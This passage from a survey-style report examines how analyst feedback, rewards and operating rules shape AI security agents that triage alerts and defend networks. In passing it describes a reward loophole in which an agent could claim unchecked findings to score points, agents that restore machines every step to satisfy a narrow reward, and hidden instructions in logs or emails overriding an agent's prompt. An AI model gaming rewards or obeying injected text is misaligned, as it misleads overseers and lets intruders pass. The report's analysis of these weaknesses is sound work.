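As a result, the companion could repeatedly lack the same fact. It labeled 40 alerts "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule, which flags connections to a service that makes a private device reachable from the internet. These connections look odd in isolation, but students at this university often set them up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion could not have found it out with any of its tools.

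A single instruction might have settled most of those 15 alerts: "Tunnels from student devices are common here; escalate if a university server opens one." The second half of the instruction matters, as it did with the backup, because intruders use the same services to keep access to machines they have broken into.

### Learning from the evidence analysts consult

Analysts don't always have time to write instructions, and they may not be able to put everything they do into words. A system can also learn from demonstrations, records of how someone carried out a task. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistant that learns which evidence analysts consult for different kinds of alert and suggests evidence for new alerts.

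Each recorded investigation is a series of states and actions. Each state contains the alert's initial features and the evidence collected so far. Each action either requests another type of evidence, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, or ends the investigation with a verdict. A short demonstration might consist of requesting packet counts, requesting header information, and classifying the alert as harmless.

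The assistant then uses imitation learning, in which a system learns to act like the people or programs in its examples. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the next recorded action from the current state. The version that worked best here, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks against each other. One chooses actions, and the other learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The first earns more reward when the second fails.

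The demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning agents, which Singh and colleagues trained to classify events in two public datasets and used as simulated analysts in place of human ones. For each of ten subsets per dataset, ContextBuddy learned from 300 of the agents' investigations, with about nine actions in each.

These stand-ins tended to request more types of evidence than a busy person might. Their reward added 0.2 points for each new type of evidence they requested and subtracted 0.02 per request, so they gained 0.18 points from each new type even if it was irrelevant to the alert. A real analyst loses time with every lookup. Some of what ContextBuddy learned about gathering evidence may therefore have come from the designers' reward.

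ContextBuddy raised the simulated analysts' F1 score by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. F1 combines the share of real attacks that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The simulated analysts accepted extra evidence whenever it made their classifier more confident. In about 15 cases, this led them to abandon a correct decision.

Singh and colleagues also tested the assistant with 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified four alerts while seeing all the evidence and four similar ones while seeing only the evidence ContextBuddy selected. Average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

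With so few alerts, it helps to convert the percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Type of alert | Correct with all evidence | Correct with selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear attack | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Clearly harmless event | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless event that the classifier took for an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Attack that the classifier took for harmless | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
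| Total | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 |

Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one type of alert, and the comparison included only two alerts of that type. The result suggests that beginners do better when software removes distracting evidence. It doesn't show that ContextBuddy can learn from experienced analysts or help them.

In a third condition, participants could switch between ContextBuddy's selection and all the evidence. Their accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and they took 183 seconds per alert. Some said afterwards that the two views seemed like two versions of the assistant that sometimes disagreed. This condition always came last, so tiredness may also have lowered the scores.

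Another weakness of demonstrations is that they show what an analyst looked at but not why. If she opens the backup schedule because the connections began at 2 a.m., an assistant might learn to suggest the schedule for every alert about that server. It might also copy an omission, because if the analysts never check which account opened the sessions, the assistant has no example of that check to learn from.

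### Scoring one step of an investigation

Feedback on a final verdict contains little information about which steps led to it. An agent might ask six questions about the backup server and reach the right answer because of only one of them. *I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) rewards each question separately by comparing it with a ranked checklist of the findings that matter most at that point.

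Their system investigates alerts about distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, chooses the next question or gives the verdict. Other agents collect the initial evidence, answer the questions from recorded network traffic, and reject verdicts that the evidence doesn't support. Of these, only Qwen3-4B is trained.

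Each checklist ranks K findings, where K varies with the situation. The finding in position k has the weight

w_k = K + 1 − k

and the reward for a proposed step is

reward = (sum of w_k² for the findings that the step targets) / (sum of w_k² for all findings)

For the backup server, a checklist might contain these four findings:

1. which account opened the sessions (squared weight 16)
2. whether the sessions match the backup schedule (9)
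3. whether the server contacted an outside address (4)
4. how much data it copied (1)

A step that targets the account and the outside address earns (16 + 4) / 30, or 0.67. A step that targets the other two findings earns 0.33, or 0.47 if it also targets the outside address. With equal weights, the three-finding step would earn 0.75 and the first step 0.50. The squared weights therefore lead the agent to pursue the most important finding rather than cover as many findings as possible.

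During training, the model proposes eight steps for the same situation. A second language model works out which findings each step targets, and the training algorithm compares the scores:

advantage = (reward of this step − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely. Nobody has to carry out the steps, so there is no need to finish an investigation for each one. The model also earns 0.2 points for asking a question instead of concluding and 0.05 for using the right format, but nothing for a correct final verdict.

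Zloof and colleagues trained the model on a simulated attack from 2000 and tested it on 1,400 alerts from a 2018 dataset, 400 of which were attacks.

| Agent that chose the questions | F1 | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, without further training | 0.701 | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to copy expert models' steps | 0.609 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist in reverse order | 0.749 | 9.2% |
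| Qwen3-4B, checklist with equal weights | 0.810 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ranked checklist | 0.869 | 4.9% |

On the 1,000 harmless alerts, there were about 49 false alarms with the ranked checklist and 164 with GPT-5-mini. The order of the findings matters, since reversing it gave worse results than ignoring it. Training the model to copy good steps helped much less than scoring its own attempts, even though the steps came from much stronger models.

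Those models also supplied all of the "expert" judgement in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the steps, another language model extracted the findings from them, and a panel of three language models ranked the findings. The results therefore support using checklists to train an agent, but the study did not test checklists written and ranked by people, who may leave out findings that seem obvious or disagree about the order.

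The language models weren't fully consistent either. When one of the rankers sorted the same checklist 20 times, with the entries shuffled each time, the agreement between its rankings averaged 0.692, where 1 means identical rankings. The study didn't measure whether the rankings were right.

The reward also has a loophole because the scoring model looks for findings in the agent's reasoning as well as in its question, and deducts nothing for unsupported claims. An agent could earn points by asserting, before it had checked, that the backup account opened the sessions. An analyst would want the agent to check first, since an unsupported claim about the account could allow an intruder's sessions to pass as a backup.

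The test also has limits. The 2018 attack was a simple flood and may have been easier to recognise than the multi-stage attack used for training. Zloof and colleagues didn't check how well an agent could do just by recognising which detection rule had fired. They also didn't have the large models that wrote the checklists investigate alerts, so the small model may not beat the best models available, even though it beat GPT-5-mini. If only 1% of alerts were real attacks, about 85% of the alerts the small model flagged would be false.

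### An adviser that leaves after training

Advice can also help an agent that takes defensive actions. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) tests an approach in which a language model advises a reinforcement-learning agent during training but is not part of the finished system. The agent defends simulated networks of 13 machines in CybORG, the simulator Mujtaba and colleagues also used.

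The software collects situations in which the intruder has just spread to a new machine. At regular intervals, it shows up to 20 of the recent failures to the language model, which recommends an action for each affected machine, such as analysing it, removing the intruder's access or restoring it. The agent stays free to do something else. If it takes a recommended action when the intruder reaches that machine, the software adds a small bonus to its reward:

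new reward = old reward + 0.01 × weight of the action

The recommended action has a weight of 1, and related actions have weights between 0.15 and 0.5. Even the largest bonus is tiny compared with the 1-point penalty for restoring a machine in the simulator's reward, described earlier. Bad advice can therefore influence the agent slightly but can't easily outweigh the consequences of the agent's actions.

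The recommendations expire after a fixed number of training rounds, and the bonuses return to weak default values. This keeps old advice from steering an agent that now fails in different ways. But the agent retains what it learned from the advice, because that is stored in the policy's weights.

The following scores are averages after 300,000 training steps, and a score closer to zero is better.

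| Simulation and attacker | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, attacker heading straight for the key server | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, attacker exploring the network | −27.7 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, attacker heading straight for the key server | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, attacker exploring the network | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice mainly helped the agent learn faster. Against the exploring attacker in CAGE 2, the advised agent was 41 points ahead after 100,000 steps but fewer than 2 points ahead at the end.

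Part of the improvement may have come from a fixed rule to restore newly infected machines rather than from the language model. If the model gives no recommendation for a machine that the intruder has just reached, the software automatically gives the full bonus for restoring that machine. Martinez and colleagues don't report a test of that rule alone.

All of the advice came from a language model, but a person could plausibly provide it. Training takes 300,000 steps, or about 146 rounds of 2,048 steps each. The software first consults the model after 20 rounds and then every 10 rounds, for a total of 13 consultations covering at most 260 situations. An analyst could work through these in a few days, whereas L2DHF collected an answer for every alert it deferred. Nobody has yet shown that an analyst's advice would help as much, and the simulator might have to pause for hours while the analyst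 responds.

This method also discards the adviser's reasons, keeping only "restore this machine" and a weight. If the adviser recommended restoring the server because an unknown account was active on it, the agent can learn that condition only if the account is visible in its observations and the bonuses happen to coincide with the account's activity.

### How long the feedback lasts

An analyst may have to explain the same thing to an AI system more than once, depending on where her explanation ends up.

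| Form of the feedback | When it can first affect a decision | What ends its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Message in one investigation | At once | A new investigation, unless the system saves the message |
| System prompt | Next investigation | An edit, or a switch to another prompt |
| Stored note | Next search that finds it | Deletion, or searches that miss it |
| Demonstration | After the next training run | Retraining on other examples |
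| Checklist used as a reward | After the next training run | Further training |
| Temporary advice during training | Next training update | The bonus expires, but its effect on the policy can remain |

Feedback stored as text is the easiest to withdraw because someone can find the sentence and delete it. Once training has built a reason into the model's weights, it is as hard to undo as a mistaken training label. Lasting feedback can also become outdated. ContextBuddy will keep suggesting old evidence after the company changes its tools, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it would need periodic retraining.

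Many security agents can store information for a long time, but that information seldom comes from analysts' feedback. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and lists 57 under long-term memory. This category includes both agents that remember their earlier attempts and agents that only look things up in a fixed collection of reference material, so the count is a poor measure of how many learn from experience.

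They list 42 papers in which agents revise their memory, plans or preferences in response to feedback. By "feedback" they mean the results of running a command, failed attempts, the agent's criticism of its own work, and validation results. For example, a penetration-testing agent (one that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) might remember that an exploit failed. An analyst's explanation could in principle enter the same memory, but the category doesn't require human input.

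Such input seems to be rare, judging by the survey's figures on human involvement. Nie and colleagues classify 95% of the systems as able to run fully autonomously, 8% as having a human on the loop, 5% as having a human in the loop, and 3% as interactive. A system can belong to more than one group. The agent hands its findings to a person for review in 12% of the papers, but it asks a human expert for help in only one paper. Many of these agents look for software flaws or attack test systems, so SOC products may involve people more often.

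PropertyGPT, one of the systems in the survey, reuses people's reasoning without retraining. It checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its database holds formal statements, written by people, of what certain contracts must and must not do. For a new contract, it retrieves a similar statement, adapts it, and corrects the draft using error messages from a compiler and a prover, which tests whether the statement holds. A SOC could store explained verdicts in a similar way, but it has no prover to check whether an old explanation fits a new alert.

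### What reasons cost, and how they go wrong

An analyst who handles 100 alerts a day and takes 30 seconds to explain each verdict spends 50 minutes a day on explanations. Most would be of little use, because the system already handles similar alerts correctly or will never see another one like it. It makes more sense to ask for a reason when an analyst overrules the system or when the same alert keeps coming back, as with the 15 tunnel alerts at the university.

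Detailed feedback on single steps takes analysts more time. Zloof and colleagues used 1,536 checklists for training. If an analyst needed five minutes to write and rank each one, the set would take 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, and would cover only one family of attacks. Language models may be able to draft the checklists for analysts to correct, but the analysts might accept a plausible order without thinking it through.

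Some reasons are too vague to use. "Usual backup noise" makes sense to a colleague on the same shift, but it doesn't identify the account, the time or the limit. A language model may apply the phrase to any large copy from any server. The form could instead ask the analyst to state briefly what made the alert harmless and what change would make it suspicious.

Reasons can also conflict. Of the seven outright disagreements between the companion and the university's analysts, five were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a detection rule has flagged its traffic as malicious. One analyst might tell the agent to trust a clean reputation, while another might tell it to ignore reputation because attackers rent servers from respectable cloud companies. If each keeps a personal prompt, the same alert can get different verdicts depending on who opens it. Putting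 both instructions into a shared prompt would leave the choice to the model, so someone with authority over the SOC's standards has to settle the question first.

A clear reason can still be too broad or too narrow. The analyst's sentence about the backup doesn't account for theft of the backup account, and it will cause unnecessary escalations if the company renames the account or moves the backup to Saturday. Storing the date and author with each reason would help the team review it after such a change.

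Before relying on a new reason, the team can test it on copies of the original alert with one detail changed. In the backup example, the team could run the agent on the original alert, on a copy with an administrator's account, and on a copy with the time moved to Wednesday afternoon. The agent should close the original, escalate the copy with the administrator's account, and investigate the Wednesday copy further, because the exception no longer applies. If it closes all three, it has learned the exception but not its limits, and the analyst's explanation has had the same effect as a click on "false positive".

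## Setting goals and changing priorities during an attack

An agent can classify every alert from the backup server correctly and still respond in a way the company doesn't want. Suppose an intruder really has taken over the server one Sunday. Isolating it would stop the intruder from copying data but would also end that week's backup. A law firm with confidential files might isolate the server at once, while a hospital whose other systems depend on it might keep it running. This choice depends on what the policy optimises, so verdicts and explanations about alerts don't settle it. Deciding what the policy optimises is the broadest way people can shape it, because that decision affects every action the agent takes, including its responses to attacks no analyst has seen.

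### How the form of a reward changes behaviour

In research simulators, the reward is usually a sum of many hand-picked penalties, as in the CybORG formula. Such a reward is dense: the agent gains or loses points at nearly every step. A sparse reward gives points only in a few situations, such as when the attacker holds no machines. Dense rewards guide the agent more often, but each number in them also sets a priority, which may have consequences the designer didn't foresee.

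In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two kinds of reward in two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. In Yawning Titan, an attacker moves along a chain of 2 to 50 machines. MiniCAGE is a faster version of a 13-machine CybORG network. For each reward and setting, the researchers trained 25 agents and tested them in 1,000 games of 100 steps.

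Each reward has its own scale, so Bates and colleagues needed a common measure. They counted the largest number of machines the attacker held at any point in each step. This count also includes attacks that ordinary scoring misses. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the network is clean when the step ends.

| Reward in Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, MiniCAGE |
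|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if the attacker holds nothing, −1 if it holds everything | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse: +1 if the attacker holds nothing | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | – |
| Sparse: −1 if the attacker holds everything | 10.29 | 2.77 |

In MiniCAGE, the researchers adapted the sparse rewards to the layout of the network and used CybORG's standard reward as the dense one.

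The simple dense reward penalises almost exactly what the final score measures, yet agents trained on it left more than twice as many machines compromised as agents that earned a point only when the network was clean. A designer can therefore choose a sensible goal and still get a worse agent, because the reward also affects how easily the agent learns. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents trained on the clean-network reward found the optimal policy, and none of those trained on the dense rewards did. The advantage was much smaller when the order of moves was random, as it would be in a real attack. In that case, the clean-network agents lost 27 of the 50 machines on average, and the dense-reward agents lost 31 or 32.

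The worst reward subtracted a point only when the attacker controlled everything. An agent with this reward gets little information about how to avoid that outcome, and even less as it improves, because total defeats become rarer.

In MiniCAGE the overall scores were close, but the agents defended the network in very different ways.

| Average per 100-step game in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive reward | Standard reward |
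|---|---|---|
| Restores of ordinary users' machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 3.0 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Times the attacker had full control of an enterprise machine | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Times the attacker had full control of the operational server | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Times the attacker disrupted the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The penalties in the standard reward help to explain the difference. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step a user machine is infected and 1 point for each restore, so restoring a user machine improves the score only if it would otherwise stay infected for more than ten steps. The agent loses 1 point for each step an enterprise machine is infected, so restoring one improves the score almost immediately. This steers the agent towards enterprise machines, even though the attacker has to go through a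 user machine to reach them.

Bates and colleagues argue that the sparse reward matches defenders' goals better because it keeps the attacker among the least important machines. But the attacker disrupted the operational server, its final target, about nine times as often under the sparse reward. In the worst 5% of cases, agents trained with the sparse reward also lost more machines (3.11 versus 2.02). A factory that can replace its laptops but can't stop its production line might reasonably prefer the agent trained with the standard reward. The researchers' common measure doesn't show which agent would suit such a factory better, because it counts a laptop and the operational server as one machine each.

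A simple goal can also leave out something the company cares about. In MiniCAGE, the sparse agents restored machines less often than the standard ones (66 times a game against 86), even though their reward had no penalty for restoring. In Yawning Titan, however, when the attacker moved first, they restored a machine in each of the 100 steps. That kept the network clean at the end of each step, which was all they were rewarded for, but in a real company each restore would interrupt someone's work. Before accepting a trained agent, whoever sets the goal should look at what it does as well as its score.

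### Mixing two policies while the attack is under way

Changing a reward affects behaviour only after more training, which is too slow if priorities change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave the trained policy unchanged and mix it with another policy that favours the current priority.

The priorities come from the "CIA triad", three standard aims of information security. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who shouldn't see it, integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to it, and availability means keeping services running for legitimate users. The simulated network has three types of critical server. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and front-end servers, and availability on all three.

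The policy that favours a priority needs no training. The software scores each possible action by how much it would immediately help the servers behind that priority, then measures how far that score falls short of the best attainable one. An action with shortfall d gets a probability proportional to e^(−d), so an action whose shortfall is 3 units smaller than another's is about 20 times as likely to be chosen.

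The agent then chooses its action from a weighted average of the two policies:

π = (1 − α) × π_RL + α × π_align

Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is the policy that favours the priority, and α is a number from 0 to 1. Griffith and colleagues also called their method policy shaping, but they multiplied probabilities instead of averaging them.

Suppose an intruder may have reached the database, and the company's priority is confidentiality. With invented probabilities, one step might look like this:

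| Action | Trained policy | Confidentiality policy | Mixed, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Restore the operational server | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| Keep watching | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

For the database, the probability is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45. Raising α to 0.9 would increase it to 0.73, and setting α to 0 would return it to 0.10. The agent's weights stay the same, so it learns nothing from the change, and reversing the change requires no retraining.

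Setting α to 0.5, however, has the same effect as tossing a coin at each step to decide which policy to follow, so the mixture isn't a compromise plan. If the trained policy would analyse a machine in one step and clean it in the next, the coin toss may select the other policy after the analysis, and the next step then goes to the database instead.

### Adding a bonus and retraining

The alternative is to put the priority into the reward and train a new agent:

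reward = usual reward + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the agent's action helps the chosen priority and 0 if it doesn't. The designer sets λ, the weight on the bonus. Mujtaba and colleagues tried values of λ up to 3, after adjusting the usual reward to a standard scale.

An agent trained this way can learn to pursue both aims at once, for example by stopping the intruder on a machine that leads to both the database and the operational server. But each new priority requires another training run, which took 500,000 steps on the smallest network. A company could train one agent per priority in advance and switch between them, though it would have to retrain them all whenever its network changed substantially.

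The bonus is also meant to change which policy is best. Designers sometimes add rewards only to speed up learning. Bates and colleagues point out that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged only if, roughly, the agent loses as many points for moving away from a good state as it gains for moving towards it. A bonus given each time the agent helps the database doesn't meet this condition, so a λ that is too high could make the agent keep helping the database while attackers take over the rest of the network.

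### What happened in the simulations

Mujtaba and colleagues tested both approaches in CybORG's CAGE 2 scenario, on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts. They trained five agents per method from different random starting points and ran each for 100 games of 200 to 500 steps. In the results below, the attacker wanders through the network looking for the critical servers, and the priority is confidentiality.

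Alignment is the share of steps in which the agent chooses an action that helps the priority. Damage combines the harm to all three aims, with 60% of the weight on confidentiality. The reward covers only the rest of the network.

| Defender | Alignment, 16 hosts | Alignment, 61 hosts | Damage, 61 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
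| Retrained with a bonus, λ = 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −4,028 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −4,560 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −16,992 |

On the smallest network, agents retrained with the bonus reached an average alignment of about 0.91 across the three priorities. On the largest, they scored 0.06 for confidentiality, 0.21 for integrity and 0.00 for availability. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too weak a signal as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. This fits Bates and colleagues' conclusion that agents must receive a reward often enough to learn from it. But Mujtaba and colleagues retrained the agents with the original agent's training settings, so better tuning might have prevented some of the drop.

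The alignment score exaggerates the differences between the methods. The trained policy scored zero because the researchers had deliberately left the critical servers out of its reward. At α = 1, the agent follows a policy that selects the actions the measure counts, so a score near 1.0 was almost guaranteed. An even mixture of the two policies should score near 0.5, and it did.

Damage is more informative than the alignment score. At 61 hosts, the retrained confidentiality agent had an alignment of only 0.06 but still cut the damage from 0.61 to 0.35, close to the 0.31 of the mixed policies. For availability, the collapse in alignment did reflect a failure, since retraining left the damage at 0.61. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 doubled the alignment score but did not reduce the damage, and it nearly quadrupled the loss on the rest of the network.

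At every network size, full shaping towards confidentiality left the rest of the network with a lower reward than an agent that took no defensive action. With availability as the priority, the reward at 61 hosts fell to −47,764, a loss of about 96 points a step. That is more than the published formula allows even if the attacker held every machine. The software must count some losses differently, perhaps by subtracting points for several disrupted services in one step, so the ranking of the defenders is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

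The loss also depends on the attacker. On the smallest network, an even mixture that favoured confidentiality lost 404 points against an attacker who went for the critical servers, but only 75 against one who went for the operational server. The paper's estimates of the α that gives the best trade-off range from 0.65 to 0.79, depending on the attacker and the priority, but someone choosing α during an attack wouldn't know which attacker they faced.

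### Letting a rule change the priority

Mujtaba and colleagues' adaptive version uses a fixed rule, so no one has to make this choice during an attack. The rule checks the agent's observations at every step and sets α to 1 if an attack has affected any server the priority concerns, and to 0 otherwise.

On the smallest network, the adaptive agent's alignment was about 0.52, only slightly above the 0.51 for a constant α of 0.5. It was better at leaving the trained policy alone when there was no need to interfere. Against the attacker who ignored the critical servers, the confidentiality version scored −731, almost the same as the trained policy's −729, while the constant mixture scored −804.

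The rule reacts one step late because it waits for a server to show signs of the attack. This delay is more serious for confidentiality than for availability, because it makes an outage only slightly longer, but restoring a server can't undo the copying of a customer database. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore suggest changing priorities in response to earlier warning signs. However, harmless activity produces many of the same signs. For example, if a rule changed priorities whenever one machine opened sessions on many others, harmless activity would trigger it every Sunday at 2 a.m.

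An automatic switch can also overreact. On the 61-host network, the adaptive agent for availability cut the damage to 0.08, but its reward for everything else was −17,074, again worse than doing nothing. An attacker who noticed the pattern could keep disturbing a critical server to draw the defence away from the real target, a tactic the study didn't test.

No operator took part in these experiments. The researchers chose the critical servers, the 60% weight on confidentiality, the values of α and λ, and the switching rule. They list learning from human feedback as future work. The results show that software can change an agent's priorities without retraining. The experiments did not test whether an analyst under pressure would choose the right priority or recognise when to change it back.

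### Operating rules in products

Commercial products mostly give customers a different kind of control. In August 2026, the security company SentinelOne announced that its Purple AI agent could investigate alerts, reach verdicts and carry out responses. The company says security teams decide beforehand where the agent acts alone and where it stops for a person's approval, and that they can trace and override each action. SentinelOne expected the new workflow features to be generally available later that quarter. It also reported more than 8,500 critical investigations a day but gave no error rate for the verdicts or responses.

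CrowdStrike, a competitor, describes similar controls. Teams set a level of autonomy for each agent. When an agent tries to use a sensitive tool, it pauses until an analyst approves or rejects the request. Analysts document their reasons for rejecting a request, and these could become the kind of feedback discussed in the previous section.

These settings are operating rules, so they limit what the agent does without teaching it anything. Suppose its policy gives a 70% probability to isolating the backup server, 20% to asking the administrator and 10% to watching. A rule against isolating servers might remove the first option and rescale the others to 67% and 33%, but the policy's own probabilities would stay at 70%, 20% and 10%.

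The rule doesn't change the agent's aim either. If an operator set α to 1 to protect the database while a rule required approval for every database restore, the agent in the earlier example would request approval for 80% of its moves. The people who set priorities and the people who write rules therefore need to test the two together.

A rule can still influence later learning by limiting what the agent experiences. An agent that isn't allowed to isolate servers gets no data on what happens when it does, so a year of operation won't show whether it has become safe to relax the rule. The SOC can partly solve this by recording each blocked proposal and having an analyst judge afterwards whether isolation would have been right, but the record won't show what the isolation would have disrupted.

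SentinelOne's agent may improve for other reasons. In *SentinelOne CEO Tomer Weingarten On Autonomous SOC AI* (Alspach, 2026), the chief executive says the vendor finds unusual cases in large-scale use and refines the system. A customer who forbids an action protects its own network whether or not the vendor learns why.

A company can enforce a rule more firmly through an AI agent's permissions than through its prompt. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably follow a prompt instruction not to disable a privileged account without approval. If the limit really matters, he argues, the agent shouldn't have that permission at all unless the workflow includes an approval step. Security agents read emails, tickets and logs that an attacker may have written, and hidden instructions in them might override the prompt, but they can't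 grant the agent a permission its account lacks.

Slankamenac would set an agent's limits according to the consequences of its actions. The agent could gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, because the effect is small and easy to undo. It would need approval for many actions that are harder to reverse or affect more of the company, and some actions would remain off-limits. Requiring approval for every step would bring back the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

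### Who should set the priorities

The people who can change an agent's goals and limits don't see the same things.

| Who | What they can usually change | What they see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The reward, the available actions, how policies mix | Behaviour across many simulated attacks | What a particular company can't afford to lose |
| Business and security leads | Priorities, permissions, approval rules | What an outage or a leak would cost | How a priority changes individual actions |
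| Analysts on shift | Approvals, and perhaps the priority during an attack | The evidence in the current case | Effects on parts of the network they aren't watching |

Developers have the broadest influence but know the least about local conditions. The standard CybORG reward makes the penalty for restoring a machine equal to the penalty for ten steps of infection on a user's machine, and this choice affects every agent trained on that reward. A customer buying such an agent would not see the penalties or their effects unless the vendor published them or let the customer run tests.

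In Slankamenac's division of labour, leadership decides which processes the company can't interrupt and which can tolerate some mistakes, and security specialists turn those decisions into permissions and controls. Analysts check the agent's work and tune its rules. The question about the backup server therefore goes to people who know how losing a week's backup would affect the company. SentinelOne seems to assume something similar, since it says that only administrators can activate its agent's investigations and that access depends on a person's role.

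But leaders may choose a limit on mistakes without knowing how accurate the system must be to meet it. Slankamenac suggests they might accept that 1% or 2% of automatic actions will be mistakes. In the SOC described at the beginning, one alert in 10,000 is a real attack. Even a system that caught every attack there could act on only about one in 490,000 harmless alerts if mistakes were to stay below 2% of its actions. The SOC would have to restrict automatic action to a small set of alerts with much stronger evidence, and its specialists need to explain this to the leaders before the leaders approve the limit.

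Analysts are the only people likely to be watching when priorities have to change at short notice. They may know, for example, that the intruder has switched from trying to disrupt services to copying files. But to choose α freely, they would have to weigh losses across the whole network, and in the simulations the same setting could lead to losses five times as large against one attacker as against another. A safer design would offer a few settings that developers have tested and leads have approved, such as "protect customer data", each with a plain statement of what the agent will neglect.

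If priority settings are approved in advance, an analyst could choose one such as "protect customer data" during an attack without a manager's approval. Any other change would need a lead's consent. The software should record who made the change and why. It should also cancel the change when the incident closes. Otherwise, the next shift could inherit an agent that still protects the database and ignores the operational server.

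## What human involvement does to response time

A person who approves each defensive action can stop an AI system's mistakes, but a real attack continues while the system waits for approval. The harm from this delay depends on how fast the intruder moves and how long the person takes to respond. Often, most of the delay is time the person spends on other alerts.

### The parts of response latency

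Response latency is the time from the first sign of an attack to the defensive action. It has five parts:

latency = detection + waiting + review + decision + execution

Suppose an intruder has taken over the backup server. Detection lasts from the intruder's first suspicious connection until the SIEM raises an alert. The alert then waits until an analyst is free. During the review, she finds out which account opened the sessions and whether a backup was due. She then decides whether to isolate the server, perhaps after phoning its administrator. If she does, execution is the time the software needs to cut the server off.

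| What the person does | Effect on the response under way |
|---|---|
| Approves each action beforehand | Adds waiting, review and decision to every response |
| Handles only deferred cases | Adds the same three parts, but only to those cases |
| Can veto an action within a fixed period | Adds at most that period |
| Reviews actions afterwards | Adds nothing |
| Labels, rates or explains past cases for training | Adds nothing |
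| Sets priorities and operating rules in advance | Adds almost nothing, unless a rule requires approval |

Advice during training doesn't slow the finished system. In *Ask the Expert*, for example, the adviser is no longer involved when the agent defends a network. But giving feedback and advice takes analysts' time, which can delay responses if the same analysts also handle the alert queue.

Software can also cause delays. Jalalvand and colleagues report that L2DHF needed only 10 to 40 seconds to process each hour's alerts. But if a SOC used hourly batches, as the experiment did, an alert would wait half an hour on average before the software began processing it. The design allows shorter intervals, and a SOC that wants fast responses would need them.

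### How many alerts one analyst can review

Jalalvand and colleagues assumed that an analyst has 48 minutes an hour for review and spends 1 to 4.5 minutes on each alert. At that rate, an analyst can review about 10 to 48 alerts an hour. When 400 alerts arrive every hour, that is about 3% to 12% of them, and reviewing them all would take between 9 and 38 analysts on duty at once.

Some investigations take much longer. If each one took the half-hour that Google gives as typical, an analyst would finish at most two an hour.

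A filter that passes on only as many alerts as she can review doesn't solve the problem, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose reviews take 3 minutes on average, so she can finish 16 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from alert to decision:

time in minutes = 60 / (16 − alerts arriving per hour)

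| Alerts sent to the analyst per hour | Share of her capacity | Average time from alert to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 14 | 88% | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 94% | 60 minutes |

The fifteenth alert each hour adds only a few minutes of work but doubles the average delay. At 20 alerts an hour, the backlog grows by 4 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 32 alerts are waiting, which is two more hours of work.

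The formula probably underestimates response time for a SOC under attack, since one intrusion can set off many alerts at once. The queue may be longest when a fast response matters most. Reviewing severe alerts first helps if the software has ranked them correctly, but an attack it ranks low will wait even longer.

Giving feedback during a shift also lengthens the queue. If the analyst spends 6 of her 48 minutes explaining past verdicts, her capacity falls from 16 alerts an hour to 14. With 12 alerts arriving an hour, the average time to a decision doubles from 15 minutes to 30. She could avoid this by writing her explanations when the queue is empty. Good feedback can also save time later. If it removes 2 false alarms an hour, the average time falls from 30 minutes to 15.

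### What faster reviews would change

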